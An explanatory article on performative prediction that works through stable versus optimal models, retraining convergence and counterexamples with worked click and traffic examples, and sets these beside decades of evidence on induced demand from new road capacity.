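# Optimizers that reshape the behavior they were built to predict: evidence from road traffic and deployed AI

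## How a prediction can change what it predicts

In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the outcomes it predicts. A navigation app, for example, estimates how long each route will take and recommends the quickest. A few drivers following the advice hardly change traffic, but thousands fill the quick road and make it slow. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe a crowd leaving a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. A small country road looks faster, so the drivers all turn onto it, and the estimate for that road stops being true. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish performative prediction from Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, because nobody here is trying to trick the app.

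A system that chooses its actions based on what people do now may be wrong about what they will do next, because its actions can change their behavior. Economists were arguing about this problem in the 1920s, and transport engineers have long dealt with it because drivers respond to new roads and retimed signals. Machine learning researchers took it up in 2020, when Juan Perdomo and colleagues formally defined it.

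### Who acts on the forecast

Forecasts about people can influence the decisions and beliefs they describe. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) contrasts them with forecasts in astronomy, such as the prediction of an eclipse, which has no effect on the moon. A forecast about people also has no effect if nobody hears it. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) calls such a forecast private. A public forecast is one that people hear and can react to, such as an election forecast that changes turnout or the travel time shown in an app.

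A controller acts on its own forecast, and its actions can change what people do even if they don't know the forecast. A signal system gives more green time to the street where it predicts more cars, a highway agency adds a lane where it expects congestion, and a video platform puts the videos it predicts a visitor will watch at the top of the page. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of hospitals that estimate which patients are likely to return soon after discharge and arrange extra care for those at high risk. The care changes the outcome whether or not patients see their scores. Keeping forecasts secret would therefore stop predicted travel times from influencing drivers, but signal plans based on forecasts would still affect them.

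A self-fulfilling prediction makes its outcome more likely, as when a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and gets the click by displaying it prominently. A self-defeating prediction makes its outcome less likely, as when a forecast of light traffic attracts drivers. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, attributes the difference to whether people want to do the same as others or the opposite. Drivers want to avoid other drivers, while depositors who expect a run on their bank want to withdraw their money along with everyone else.

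Either effect can make accuracy a poor measure of a model's worth. If the extra care prompted by the hospital's readmission model works, the patient stays well and the prediction counts as an error. Fybish and Susnjak compare this with a model that predicts death. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. If the patient then dies, the prediction counts as correct, although nobody has found out whether treatment would have worked.

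### The machine-learning terms

A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default starts with training data, here the records of past customers and whether they repaid. Its model contains adjustable numbers, the parameters, which researchers write together as θ. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, with a higher score for a worse miss, and training is a search for the θ with the lowest average loss on the records. The bank then deploys the model on new applicants. Ordinary practice assumes that these applicants come from the same distribution D as the old ones, so the quantity to minimize is

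Risk(θ, D) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over customers z drawn from D.

The bank's own decisions undermine that assumption. It charges applicants with a high predicted risk a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay, so some people default who would otherwise have paid. Others change their payment habits to look like safer borrowers. Perdomo and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed D with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data after the bank deploys a model with parameters θ. The bank's actual loss is then Risk(θ, D(θ)). θ appears twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the data used to judge them.

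When the data shift, the usual remedy is to collect new data, refit the model and deploy the new version. But the new version shifts the data too, so the bank has to repeat the cycle. Whether this repeated retraining ever settles (stability) is a separate question from whether a better model existed all along (optimality).

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. A hospital's patients grow older regardless of the software it uses. Fybish and Susnjak call such shifts exogenous, and they call shifts caused by the model endogenous. A triage system, for instance, may change which patients arrive without changing the link between symptoms and illness. A readmission model that prompts successful care changes the link between a patient's profile and readmission, because patients with the risky profile stop coming back.

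Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that the distribution map covers only the effect of deployment. Real data contain shifts caused by deployment and shifts with other causes at the same time. Standard drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when the data change, cannot distinguish between the two, a limitation that *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) tries to remedy. The pattern of a shift may still help identify its cause. In simulated data, *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) found that shifts with different causes produced different patterns. For example, a change in the outcome alone could lower a model's accuracy while its inputs looked the same.

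Attributing a change to a system requires a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the system. If a city widens a highway while its population is growing, some of the new traffic would have come anyway, so only the traffic above the baseline can be attributed to the new lanes.

### Delay and equilibrium on the road

Transport engineers describe a road by its flow, the number of vehicles that want to use it in a given period, and its capacity, roughly the number it can carry in that period before service becomes poor. Travel time depends on the ratio between them. The formula that planners use most, named after the Bureau of Public Roads, is

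t = t₀[1 + 0.15(v/c)⁴],

where t₀ is the travel time on an empty road, v is the flow and c the capacity. (The 0.15 and the 4 are default values, and planners with good local data can fit their own.) Because of the fourth power, delay stays small until the road is nearly full and then climbs steeply. At capacity a trip takes 15 percent longer than on an empty road. At twice capacity it takes 3.4 times as long. A flow above capacity sounds impossible, but it only means that more drivers want the road than it can carry, and the added time stands for the queue.

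*Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) applies the formula to 7,000 drivers who have an hour to get from one place to another by either of two routes. The short route takes 10 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 2,200 vehicles an hour. The long route takes 20 minutes when empty and can carry 4,400. If 2,000 drivers start on the short route and 5,000 on the long one, the formula gives travel times of 11 and 25 minutes, so an app that goes by current times will recommend the short route. If 3,000 drivers follow the recommendation and switch, the short route will take 50 minutes and the long one 20.

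Drivers stop having an incentive to switch only when 3,624 of them use the short route and 3,376 use the long one, because both routes then take 21.0 minutes. This is a user equilibrium, a traffic pattern in which no driver can save time by being the only one to change route. It follows from assuming that drivers want the fastest route and know the travel times. Boyles and colleagues think both assumptions are fair approximations for commuters but poor ones for tourists around a national park. Field measurements are needed to determine how closely drivers with navigation apps approach this pattern.

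Equilibrium also explains how improving a road can fail to shorten anyone's trip. In a second example from the same book, 30 drivers choose between a road that always takes 50 minutes and a road that takes 45 minutes plus one minute for every car on it. Five drivers use the second road, and everyone travels for 50 minutes. Engineers then improve the second road so that it takes 40 minutes plus half a minute per car. A planner who assumed that drivers would not change roads would forecast a trip of 42.5 minutes for the five drivers already on it. But fifteen more drivers switch to the improved road, and everyone's trip again takes 50 minutes.

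Both examples hold the number of drivers fixed, but faster travel may also lead people to make trips they otherwise wouldn't. Economists measure such responses with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity per one percent change in another. If driving has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to road capacity, 10 percent more capacity leads to 5 percent more driving.

### Can a public forecast come true?

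Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later founded game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, thought that any widely accepted economic forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure," as Friedman recounts in *Fortune Tellers* (2014). He compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes pursuing Professor Moriarty, because each man acts on a guess about the other, who is guessing too, and the chain of guesses has no end. Morgenstern wrote his 1928 book on economic forecasting during a fellowship at Harvard, according to MacTutor's *Oskar Morgenstern*. Friedman adds that he also had a less fundamental objection to the curves published by Harvard's well-known forecasting service, which was that an economy is too complex to show regular patterns.

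The app that forecast 11 minutes and got 50 fits this account well, but a different published forecast might still have been correct. Grunberg and Modigliani made this point in 1954, as did Herbert Simon in his work on election forecasts. Call the published forecast ŷ, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome after people react to it. The forecast is correct if ŷ = R(ŷ), which makes ŷ a fixed point of R. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a fixed point must exist if the outcome stays within a bounded range and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome cannot be below the forecast at the bottom of the range or above it at the top, so if R is continuous, the two must be equal somewhere in the range.

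Suppose a published time of 15 minutes attracts 5,000 drivers to the short route, and each additional minute in the forecast deters 200 of them. The delay formula gives the actual travel time for those who take it.

| Published time (minutes) | Drivers on the short route | Actual time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5,000 | 50.0 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 26.4 |
| 21.64 | 3,672 | 21.64 |
| 25 | 3,000 | 15.2 |
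| 30 | 2,000 | 11.0 |

Drivers react to each forecast, and their reaction changes how long the trip takes. A forecast of 20 minutes turns out too low and one of 25 minutes too high, but a forecast of 21.64 minutes is correct because drivers' reaction to it produces a trip of that length.

Continuity is essential here. Suppose instead that all 7,000 drivers take the short route if the published time is 21 minutes or less, and that none do if it is more. The formula, applied here well beyond any flow a real road would carry, gives 164 minutes if they all take the route and 10 if none do, so no time the app could publish would be correct.

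Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster still has to find it. A natural rule is to publish yesterday's travel time as today's forecast. With the smooth reaction in the table, a first forecast of 20 minutes leads to actual times of 26, 14 and 60 minutes over the first three days. Nobody takes the road after a forecast of 60, so the time falls to 10, and from then on it alternates between 93 and 10. The forecaster could avoid this by working out R in advance, but Palacio-Vera observes that doing so requires knowing, among other things, how far people will believe the forecast, which forecasters may never learn.

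Later work qualified the 1954 result. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) showed that, in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Grunberg's *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) still held that in most cases where a public prediction defeats itself, at least one correct prediction is possible.

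Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removed the need for continuity and supplied the missing method. The forecaster issues predictions, observes what follows and adjusts, efficiently arriving at forecasts that match outcomes on average, however abruptly people react. The method requires that outcomes stay within a bounded range and that the forecaster be free to randomize. With the all-or-nothing drivers, an app could randomize by publishing 20.9 minutes on one day in fourteen and 21.1 on the other days. The drive would then take 164 minutes on the rare days and 10 on the rest. Forecasts and outcomes would both average about 21 minutes, even though the forecast would be badly wrong every day.

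Perdomo shows that, beyond this toy case, a forecast can pass much stricter tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. These tests check the forecast separately for different kinds of people and different predicted values. The forecast can also have the highest loss of any in the comparison when each is judged on the data it would produce.

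## Why a model can fit its own effects and still be a poor choice

A bank can keep refitting its model of loan defaults to new borrowers until refitting no longer changes the model. No other model would then do better on the bank's current borrowers. Another model might still give the bank a lower loss because borrowers would react to it differently, but the bank has no data on those reactions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines two separate ways for a model to be the best.

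### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues call the bank's loss after deployment, Risk(θ, D(θ)), the performative risk, or PR(θ). While the bank still uses an older model φ, it can only measure Risk(θ, D(φ)), the loss of the new model on borrowers who have reacted to the old one. A model θₒ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models:

θₒ minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ.

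A model θₛ is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

θₛ minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ.

Finding an optimal model requires evaluating each candidate on the data that candidate would produce, while testing whether θₛ is stable requires evaluating every candidate on the data θₛ produces.

The ICLR Blogposts article *Performative Prediction made practical* draws this as a landscape. A point's east–west position represents the model that produced the data, its north–south position represents the model being evaluated, and its height represents the loss. On the diagonal, these two models are the same. Retraining moves the operator north or south to the lowest point for the current data, and deployment then moves the operator east or west onto the diagonal. The optimal model is the lowest point on the diagonal. A stable model is a point on the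 diagonal that is also the lowest on its north–south line.

An operator can check stability by refitting the deployed model to the data its deployment produced and seeing whether the model changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that optimality is much harder to certify, because it depends on how every other model would perform on data that nobody has collected. In traffic engineering, the counterpart to stability is a set of signal timings and flows in which each is the settled response to the other.

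### A worked example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same mathematics can describe a video platform that predicts whether visitors will click on a football video. Let X be +1 for visitors who often watch sport and −1 for everyone else, and let Y be 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. The platform displays the video more prominently to people it expects to click, which makes them more likely to do so. The probability of a click is

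P(Y = 1) = 1/2 + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the effect of a visitor's own interest and ε is the strength of the response to the prediction. The platform predicts that the probability of a click is 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared difference between that probability and Y.

While the platform uses a model φ, the true probability of a click is 1/2 + mX, where m = μ + εφ. If an event has probability p, a forecast of q has an average squared loss of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Since X² is always 1, this gives

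Risk(θ, D(φ)) = (θ − m)² + (1/4 − m²).

The term (θ − m)² is prediction error, the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. The term 1/4 − m² is the uncertainty that remains even if the forecaster knows the true probability. It is greatest when the probability of a click is 1/2 and shrinks as that probability moves toward 0 or 1.

Retraining treats m as fixed, so it can only reduce the prediction error, which it does by choosing θ = μ + εφ. The model stops changing when θ = φ. Solving θ = μ + εθ gives the stable point,

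θₛ = μ/(1 − ε).

To find the optimum, set φ equal to θ before minimizing. Multiplying out then gives

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

The slope of this curve is −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ, which is zero at

θₒ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

(Perdomo and colleagues keep ε below 1/2 − μ, so the denominator is positive.)

With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, 60 percent of the sports fans would click without any influence from the platform, so a model that fits those data has θ = 0.1. Deploying it raises the click rate, so the next refit gives θ = 0.125. Further refits give 0.131 and 0.133, and the model settles at 0.1333, below the optimum of 0.2.

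| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| Predicted click rate of sports fans | 63.3% | 70% |
| Actual click rate of sports fans | 63.3% | 65% |
| Prediction error | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Remaining uncertainty | 0.2322 | 0.2275 |
| Performative risk | 0.2322 | 0.2300 |

The stable model predicts click rates exactly. The optimal model overstates the fans' click rate by five percentage points and understates everyone else's by the same amount, yet its total loss is lower. Its forecasts make fans more likely to click and other visitors less likely to, so both groups become easier to predict. The lower uncertainty reduces the loss by 0.0047, while the prediction errors add only 0.0025.

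The platform could not discover this by testing the optimal model on its existing records. On data collected under the stable model, θ = 0.2 has a loss of 0.2367, which is worse than that of the model already in use. If the platform deployed θ = 0.2 by luck, the next routine refit would replace it with 0.15, and later refits would bring it back to 0.133. But "optimal" means only that the model minimizes the chosen loss, and a platform that wants to tell advertisers the true click rate should still prefer the stable model.

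### When retraining settles

In this example, each round of retraining cuts the distance to the stable point by three quarters. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining also converges in other cases that meet three conditions.

The data must respond gradually to the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift in the data with the earth mover's distance, W₁. If two distributions are piles of earth, this is the average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other by the shortest route. The distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models θ and θ′,

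W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖,

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between their parameters.

The loss must also be strongly convex with constant γ, meaning that it curves upward in the parameters at least as sharply as the bowl (γ/2)θ². Such a loss has one lowest point, and a given disturbance moves that point less when γ is larger.

Finally, the loss must be jointly smooth with a constant β, meaning that its slope with respect to the parameters changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in a data point. A small shift in the data therefore can't change the slope sharply.

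If all three hold and

ε < γ/β,

there is exactly one stable point, and retraining approaches it from any starting model. The proof follows a disturbance around the loop. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The slopes of the loss on those data therefore differ by at most βεd, and the lowest points differ by at most βεd/γ. A round of deployment and refitting thus multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, the distance keeps shrinking. In the click example γ and β are both 2, so the factor is simply ε, or 0.25. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds would reduce the initial distance about a thousandfold.

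This version of the theorem assumes the operator sees the whole distribution. If the operator instead sees a large enough sample in each round, retraining gets close to the stable point and stays there, but the proof requires ε to be below γ/(2β).

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail when the response to predictions is abrupt, because there may be no stable point to find. Suppose a clinic helps every patient whose predicted risk of relapse is at least one half, its help always works, and patients without it always relapse. If the model predicts a high risk for everyone, nobody relapses, so the refit predicts zero. The clinic then helps nobody, everyone relapses, and the next refit predicts one, so the predictions alternate forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice because decision-makers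 often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail however weakly people respond. The ICLR Blogposts article gives the example of a retailer setting a price to maximize revenue. If the retailer treats current demand as fixed, it expects revenue to rise linearly with price, so at each refit it chooses the highest price allowed as long as anyone is buying. Below that ceiling, a price is stable only if average demand there is zero, because the retailer then expects no other price to earn more. Perdomo and colleagues construct a similar case with a linear loss, in which the best fit jumps between the two ends of the permitted range in every round for any ε above zero. They also give counterexamples for a loss that is strongly convex but not smooth, and for a sensitivity at or above γ/β.

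The counterexamples show that retraining can fail when the conditions aren't met, but it doesn't always. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using credit records of 18,357 people. The simulated applicants could change three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk, while their true outcomes stayed the same. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly to the model and failed to settle when they responded strongly. In a variant that made one small adjustment per round instead of a full refit, the model still settled when the response was weaker, even though none of the response strengths they tried met the theorem's condition.

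A stable point can exist even when retraining doesn't reach it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that one exists whenever the loss is convex and continuous, the data respond gradually and the parameters stay within a closed, bounded range. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even though retraining fails above the threshold, this does not by itself mean such a point is hard to find by other methods.

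Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, approached strong influence differently, by assuming that part of what the model predicts does not depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of an item on a platform. This part, the stable signal, can be very small. If the operator adds a suitable penalty on the parameters (regularization), retraining converges to the direction of the stable signal, no matter how much stronger the model's own influence is. The direction gives the relative weights of the features but not their overall size, so an operator could learn which features matter most for quality and still misjudge how much they matter in total. Hardt also used this idea to offer a new explanation of why training language models on model-written text can remain stable.

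### Stable points with the highest loss

Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable point, meaning a model that retraining can settle on, lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. This is partly reassuring, because the stable model must be close to the optimal one when people respond weakly (small ε) and L is modest.

A year later, two of the same researchers showed with John Miller how little that bound can guarantee. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all. Its data always equal z = εθ, and its loss is

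ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ².

This example could describe a platform deciding how heavily to promote a new series. θ is the amount of promotion, from 0 to 1, and z is the audience's interest, which grows with promotion. The platform earns θz and pays θ²/2, and the loss is minus the profit, so β and γ are both 1. ε is 0.75, which is below the threshold of 1 for retraining to converge.

At full promotion, interest is 0.75 and profit is 0.25. Assuming interest will stay at that level, the platform's analysts calculate that cutting promotion to 0.75 would raise profit to 0.28. But when the platform makes the cut, interest falls to 0.56 and profit to 0.14. The analysts then recommend promotion of 0.56, which lowers profit to 0.08. Each refit is correct for the current data but leaves the platform worse off. The process ends with no promotion, interest or profit. This is the only stable point, but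 it is also the worst available choice, and the best was the full promotion the platform started with.

Miller and colleagues show that in this problem the stable point is the model with the highest loss whenever ε exceeds γ/(2β). Retraining converges whenever ε is below γ/β, so between these two values it reliably converges to the worst model. The distance bound still holds there, but it only guarantees that the stable and optimal models are no farther apart than the width of the permitted range. Widening that range can make the loss from choosing the stable model arbitrarily large.

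Finding the optimum is also easier below this threshold. If the data's response meets a further condition, the performative risk is convex there, so an operator can approach the optimum by steady improvement without getting stuck in a local minimum. For some kinds of response, the risk can be convex however strong the effect. Even when the risk is convex, retraining won't find the optimum, because each refit treats the current data as fixed. The operator needs anticipatory control, which means choosing a model by the behavior it will cause.

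### Lower loss through more extreme outcomes

Perdomo's 2025 paper also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, a forecast that passes the right set of strict statistical tests is performatively stable but can be far from optimal. The tests check whether real outcomes look just like outcomes drawn at random from the forecast's own probabilities. If they do, an observer would conclude that the forecaster was describing events without affecting them.

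In his example, an event's probability always differs slightly from the forecast. If the forecast p is at most 0.5, the probability is p + 0.01, and if p is above 0.5, it is p − 0.01. A forecaster who randomizes evenly between 0.5 and a number just above it will be right on average, and as the two numbers get closer, no continuous test can distinguish the forecasts from the outcomes. But the outcomes are essentially coin tosses, and the average squared loss is about 0.25, the highest possible in this setting. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, would reduce the loss to 0.01, because the event would then happen 1 percent or 99 percent of the time, respectively.

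Squared loss does not favor either of these optima, even if the event is a patient's recovery. Perdomo notes that an operator can instead choose a loss that rewards a particular outcome. That makes the effect on people deliberate rather than accidental, so someone has to decide which outcome is desirable.

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, studied how much a forecaster who minimizes performative risk changes the outcome. They split the loss into prediction error and remaining uncertainty, as in the click example, and assumed that the outcome responds in proportion to the forecast. If s is the success rate without any influence and f is the forecast, both measured from 50 percent, the new rate is

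αf + (1 − |α|)s.

A positive α means that the outcome moves toward the forecast, and a negative α means that it moves away.

Tsoy and colleagues consider a drug with a placebo effect, where patients do better if they have heard that it works. Suppose that it would help 60 percent of them and that α = 0.3. A company that publishes the past rate of 60 percent will continue to see 60 percent. Their formulas imply that a company minimizing performative risk would instead publish 67.5 percent, and the drug would then help 62.25 percent. The company's loss would be 0.2378 instead of 0.2400. At α = 0.5, it would publish 100 percent, and the drug would help 80 percent. More patients recover, but Tsoy and colleagues warn that exaggerated estimates may make it harder to find the most effective drug on the market.

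The effect is different when people move away from the forecast, as drivers do. Suppose that road A would be the less busy of two roads 60 percent of the time and that α = −0.4. Publishing 60 percent draws enough drivers to road A that it is less busy only 52 percent of the time. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is 53.3 percent, which leaves road A less busy 54.7 percent of the time. Minimizing performative risk therefore disturbs traffic less in this case than ignoring the drivers' response would.

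That result assumes drivers finish reacting before anyone judges the forecast. If an app updates its forecasts faster than drivers adapt, and drivers respond strongly, the strategy with the lowest long-run loss can make traffic swing back and forth between the roads. Tsoy and colleagues derived these results for a single yes-or-no quantity and a linear response, so the percentages are illustrative. The cause of the push toward extremes is more general. For many kinds of data, a forecaster can reduce its loss by making people more predictable.

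### Memory, delay and several operators

The distribution map D(θ) depends only on the deployed model, so deploying the same model in January and in June must produce the same data, whatever the operator did in between. The map also describes people only after they have finished reacting, and leaves out how long that takes. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect traffic to settle within hours of new route recommendations, but borrowers may take years to learn how a lending model treats them.

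*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new data depend on the previous data as well as the model. If the current distribution is Q and the model is θ, a transition map Tr gives the next distribution, Tr(θ, Q). The pair is stable when the distribution no longer changes, so that Tr(θ, Q) = Q, and θ is the best fit to Q. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two forms of retraining to converge, and shows that both end near an optimal model. Its framework also covers groups that learn about a new model at different speeds, for example because some have better information or more resources.

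Izzo, Zou and Ying (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, study the distribution that people eventually reach if the operator keeps one model in place. The long-term optimum is the model with the lowest loss on its own eventual distribution. They assume this distribution doesn't depend on where people started, which excludes cases where an early model permanently changes habits.

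An operator can underestimate its own influence when people respond with a delay. Suppose visitors in the click example complete only half of their remaining adjustment in each period. After the platform deploys its first model, θ = 0.1, the click rate of sports fans rises from 60 to 61.25 percent in the first period, but the full response would bring it to 62.5 percent. An analyst who compared the rates after one period would estimate ε as 0.125, half its true value, and would place the optimum at 0.133 instead of 0.2. Retraining still converges to the same stable point, but more slowly.

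The basic model also has a single operator, whereas drivers in one city may follow several navigation apps. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) models several learners that influence the same outcomes, each with its own strength, and finds behavior that ranges from convergence to chaos. Operators can be unstable together even if each would be stable alone. In a linear model, for example, a platform with a sensitivity of 0.6 settles if it is the only one. If two such platforms influence the same visitors and refit at the same time, their effects add up to 1.2, and small disturbances grow.

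Cooperation can instead stabilize learners. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents* (2022) studied learners that work toward a common model while each faces its own population. A joint stable solution can exist even if some of the learners would be unstable on their own.

### A navigation example that confuses the two

In *Agentic Digital Twins*, Burr, Enzer and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to digital twins, computer models that receive data from a physical system and may also act on it. In their navigation example, θ measures how aggressively an app reroutes drivers, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the most). More rerouting shortens the average trip but makes travel times less predictable. They combine the average and variance of travel time into a social cost, plot the cost of each setting under the traffic it produces, and find a minimum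 near θ = 0.3, which they call the "performatively stable equilibrium."

By the definitions that Burr and colleagues cite, 0.3 is the performative optimum. Their curve shows performative risk, which is the cost of each θ on the traffic that θ produces. To test whether 0.3 is also stable, one would hold its traffic fixed and check whether another θ has a lower cost on it. But the cost depends only on travel times, so every θ has the same cost on fixed traffic and every setting passes the test.

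Burr and colleagues make a similar mix-up in their next example, a system that controls a whole city's signals, tolls and routes. They have it minimize Risk(θ, D(θ)), which is the formula for the optimum, but then explain its "lock-in" as a consequence of stability. They reasonably worry that such a system could entrench one definition of good traffic, but this can happen in two ways that call for different remedies. If the city is at a poor stable point, trying other settings and waiting for drivers to react can reveal a better one. If the system has already found the optimum for an objective that leaves out walking or cycling, more experiments will only confirm its choice, and the city has to change the objective.

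## Induced demand: how much traffic new road capacity creates

A highway agency that widens a road because it forecasts congestion also changes how many people drive there. If it calculates the benefit from today's traffic, it makes the same mistake as a platform that tests a new model on data from the old one. Transport economists have spent decades measuring the size of this mistake. They use the capacity elasticity, ρ, which is the percentage change in vehicle-kilometers traveled per one percent change in road capacity. (Ten cars that each drive three kilometers travel 30 vehicle-kilometers.)

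If ρ is 0, drivers don't respond, and congestion falls as much as a forecast with fixed traffic predicts. Any value above 0 means induced demand, which is extra travel that happens because added capacity made travel quicker or cheaper. If ρ is between 0 and 1, traffic grows more slowly than road space, so drivers get part of the expected relief. If ρ is 1, traffic grows in step with capacity, and each lane is as full as before. If ρ is above 1, each lane is fuller than before, and congestion gets worse.

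Economists call the case of ρ = 1 the fundamental law of road congestion. The name goes back to Anthony Downs, who argued in 1962 that rush-hour traffic on urban commuter expressways rises until it reaches their maximum capacity. Downs was writing about rush-hour speed, but most later estimates of ρ use total traffic in a whole metropolitan area because nobody has comprehensive long-term speed records (Amedi 2026, *Who Drives the Fundamental Law of Road Congestion?*).

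### Where the extra traffic comes from

British officials had noticed induced demand by 1938. Goodwin's review for Britain's Department for Transport, *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits* (2026), cites a government study from that year of the Great West Road, which opened in 1925. The new road immediately carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route, yet traffic on the old route did not fall, and both roads then grew steadily busier. Some of the later growth would have happened anyway. By 1968 the Ministry of Transport estimated the extra traffic on large road schemes at 5 to 25 percent above its normal forecasts.

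A widened road can fill up at rush hour without anyone driving farther. Some drivers switch to it from a parallel street, and others who used to leave home at six to avoid the queue now leave at eight. These rerouted and retimed trips hardly change an area's daily total of vehicle-kilometers, so they hardly affect ρ. Rush-hour traffic in a city could therefore be as slow as it was before the widening, even if ρ is well below 1.

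Other responses do raise total traffic. People drive to a more distant shop or job, make trips they would have skipped, or drive instead of taking the bus. A household may also buy a car because driving has become more attractive, then use it for many trips it previously made another way or not at all. In the longer term, people and businesses move to places the new road has made easier to reach.

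Estimates of induced demand therefore depend on the area over which researchers count traffic. Counting only on the widened road can exaggerate induced demand, because some of the cars came from nearby streets. Researchers can mostly avoid this error by counting across a metropolitan area, where a car that switches streets adds little to the total.

### The estimate for American cities

Even if cities with more roads have more traffic, the roads may not have caused it. Governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow, or in declining cities they want to revive. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) dealt with this problem more carefully than earlier studies, which mostly covered a few counties or states and found elasticities of roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

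They used traffic counts from 228 metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Over those twenty years, traffic on the average area's interstate highways doubled, while their total lane length grew by only 12 percent. Even if ρ was 1, most of the traffic growth had causes other than new lanes.

Duranton and Turner estimated ρ in three ways. They got 0.86 when they compared different areas, allowing for population and geography, and 1.00 when they compared each area's change in traffic with its change in roads. The third estimate used instrumental variables, which here are things that affected how many highways an area has but have no other connection to how much people drive there today. They took these from three maps, showing the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850, the railroads of 1898 and the interstate highways planned in 1947. Nobody chose these routes in response to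 traffic in the 1980s. Explorers and railroad builders looked for easy routes, which highway engineers often followed later, and the planners of 1947 wanted to connect the main cities of their day.

This method gave 1.03, which Duranton and Turner consider the most defensible estimate. It still depends on adequate controls, because large cities received more highways under the 1947 plan and also have more traffic for other reasons. Its margin of error is about 0.2 either way, so new highways could slightly relieve congestion or slightly worsen it. For other major urban roads, the old maps were poor predictors, and simple comparisons gave 0.67 to 0.89, depending on the decade.

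If ρ is close to 1, removing cars from a highway should also have little lasting effect on traffic, because other drivers will take the space. Duranton and Turner tested this and found no evidence that areas with more buses had less interstate traffic. Too few areas had light rail for a similar test.

They also tried to trace the additional traffic to its sources.

| Source of new interstate traffic | Share of the increase |
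|---|---|
| More driving by residents | 9–39% |
| Trucks | 19–29% |
| People moving to the area | 5–21% |
| Traffic diverted from other roads | 0–10% |

These sources account for the whole increase only if each share is at the top of its range, and for a third of it if each is at the bottom. The overall response is therefore much better established than the reasons for it. The large share for trucks is a problem for British planners, whose models still assume that new roads generate no extra freight traffic. Goodwin calls this assumption untenable.

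### Why the estimates differ

Researchers using similar methods in other countries also found strong responses. *The fundamental law of highway congestion revisited* (Hsu and Zhang, 2014) estimated ρ at 1.24 to 1.34 for national expressways in Japan. Amedi reports similar findings by Chen and Klaiber (2020) for urban roads in China and by Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal (2022) for expressways in European urban areas. The response was more than proportional in both Japan and Europe.

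A ρ above 1 is puzzling if widening only lets drivers make trips they already wanted to make. Hsu and Zhang attribute much of the Japanese result to coverage. A new expressway can reach places the network did not serve before, so it attracts trips that an extra lane on an existing road would not. Those trips also use the rest of the network, so speeds can end up lower than before construction.

Applying average elasticities to individual projects is risky. UCLA ITS, a transport research institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes a calculator that combines an elasticity from the research literature with a region's existing traffic and road capacity. For 20 new lane-miles of highway in the Riverside–San Bernardino area, it forecasts 100.9 million extra vehicle-miles a year, or nearly 14,000 vehicles a day on each new lane. The calculator has become controversial because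 the region already has so much traffic that even a modest project yields a very large forecast increase.

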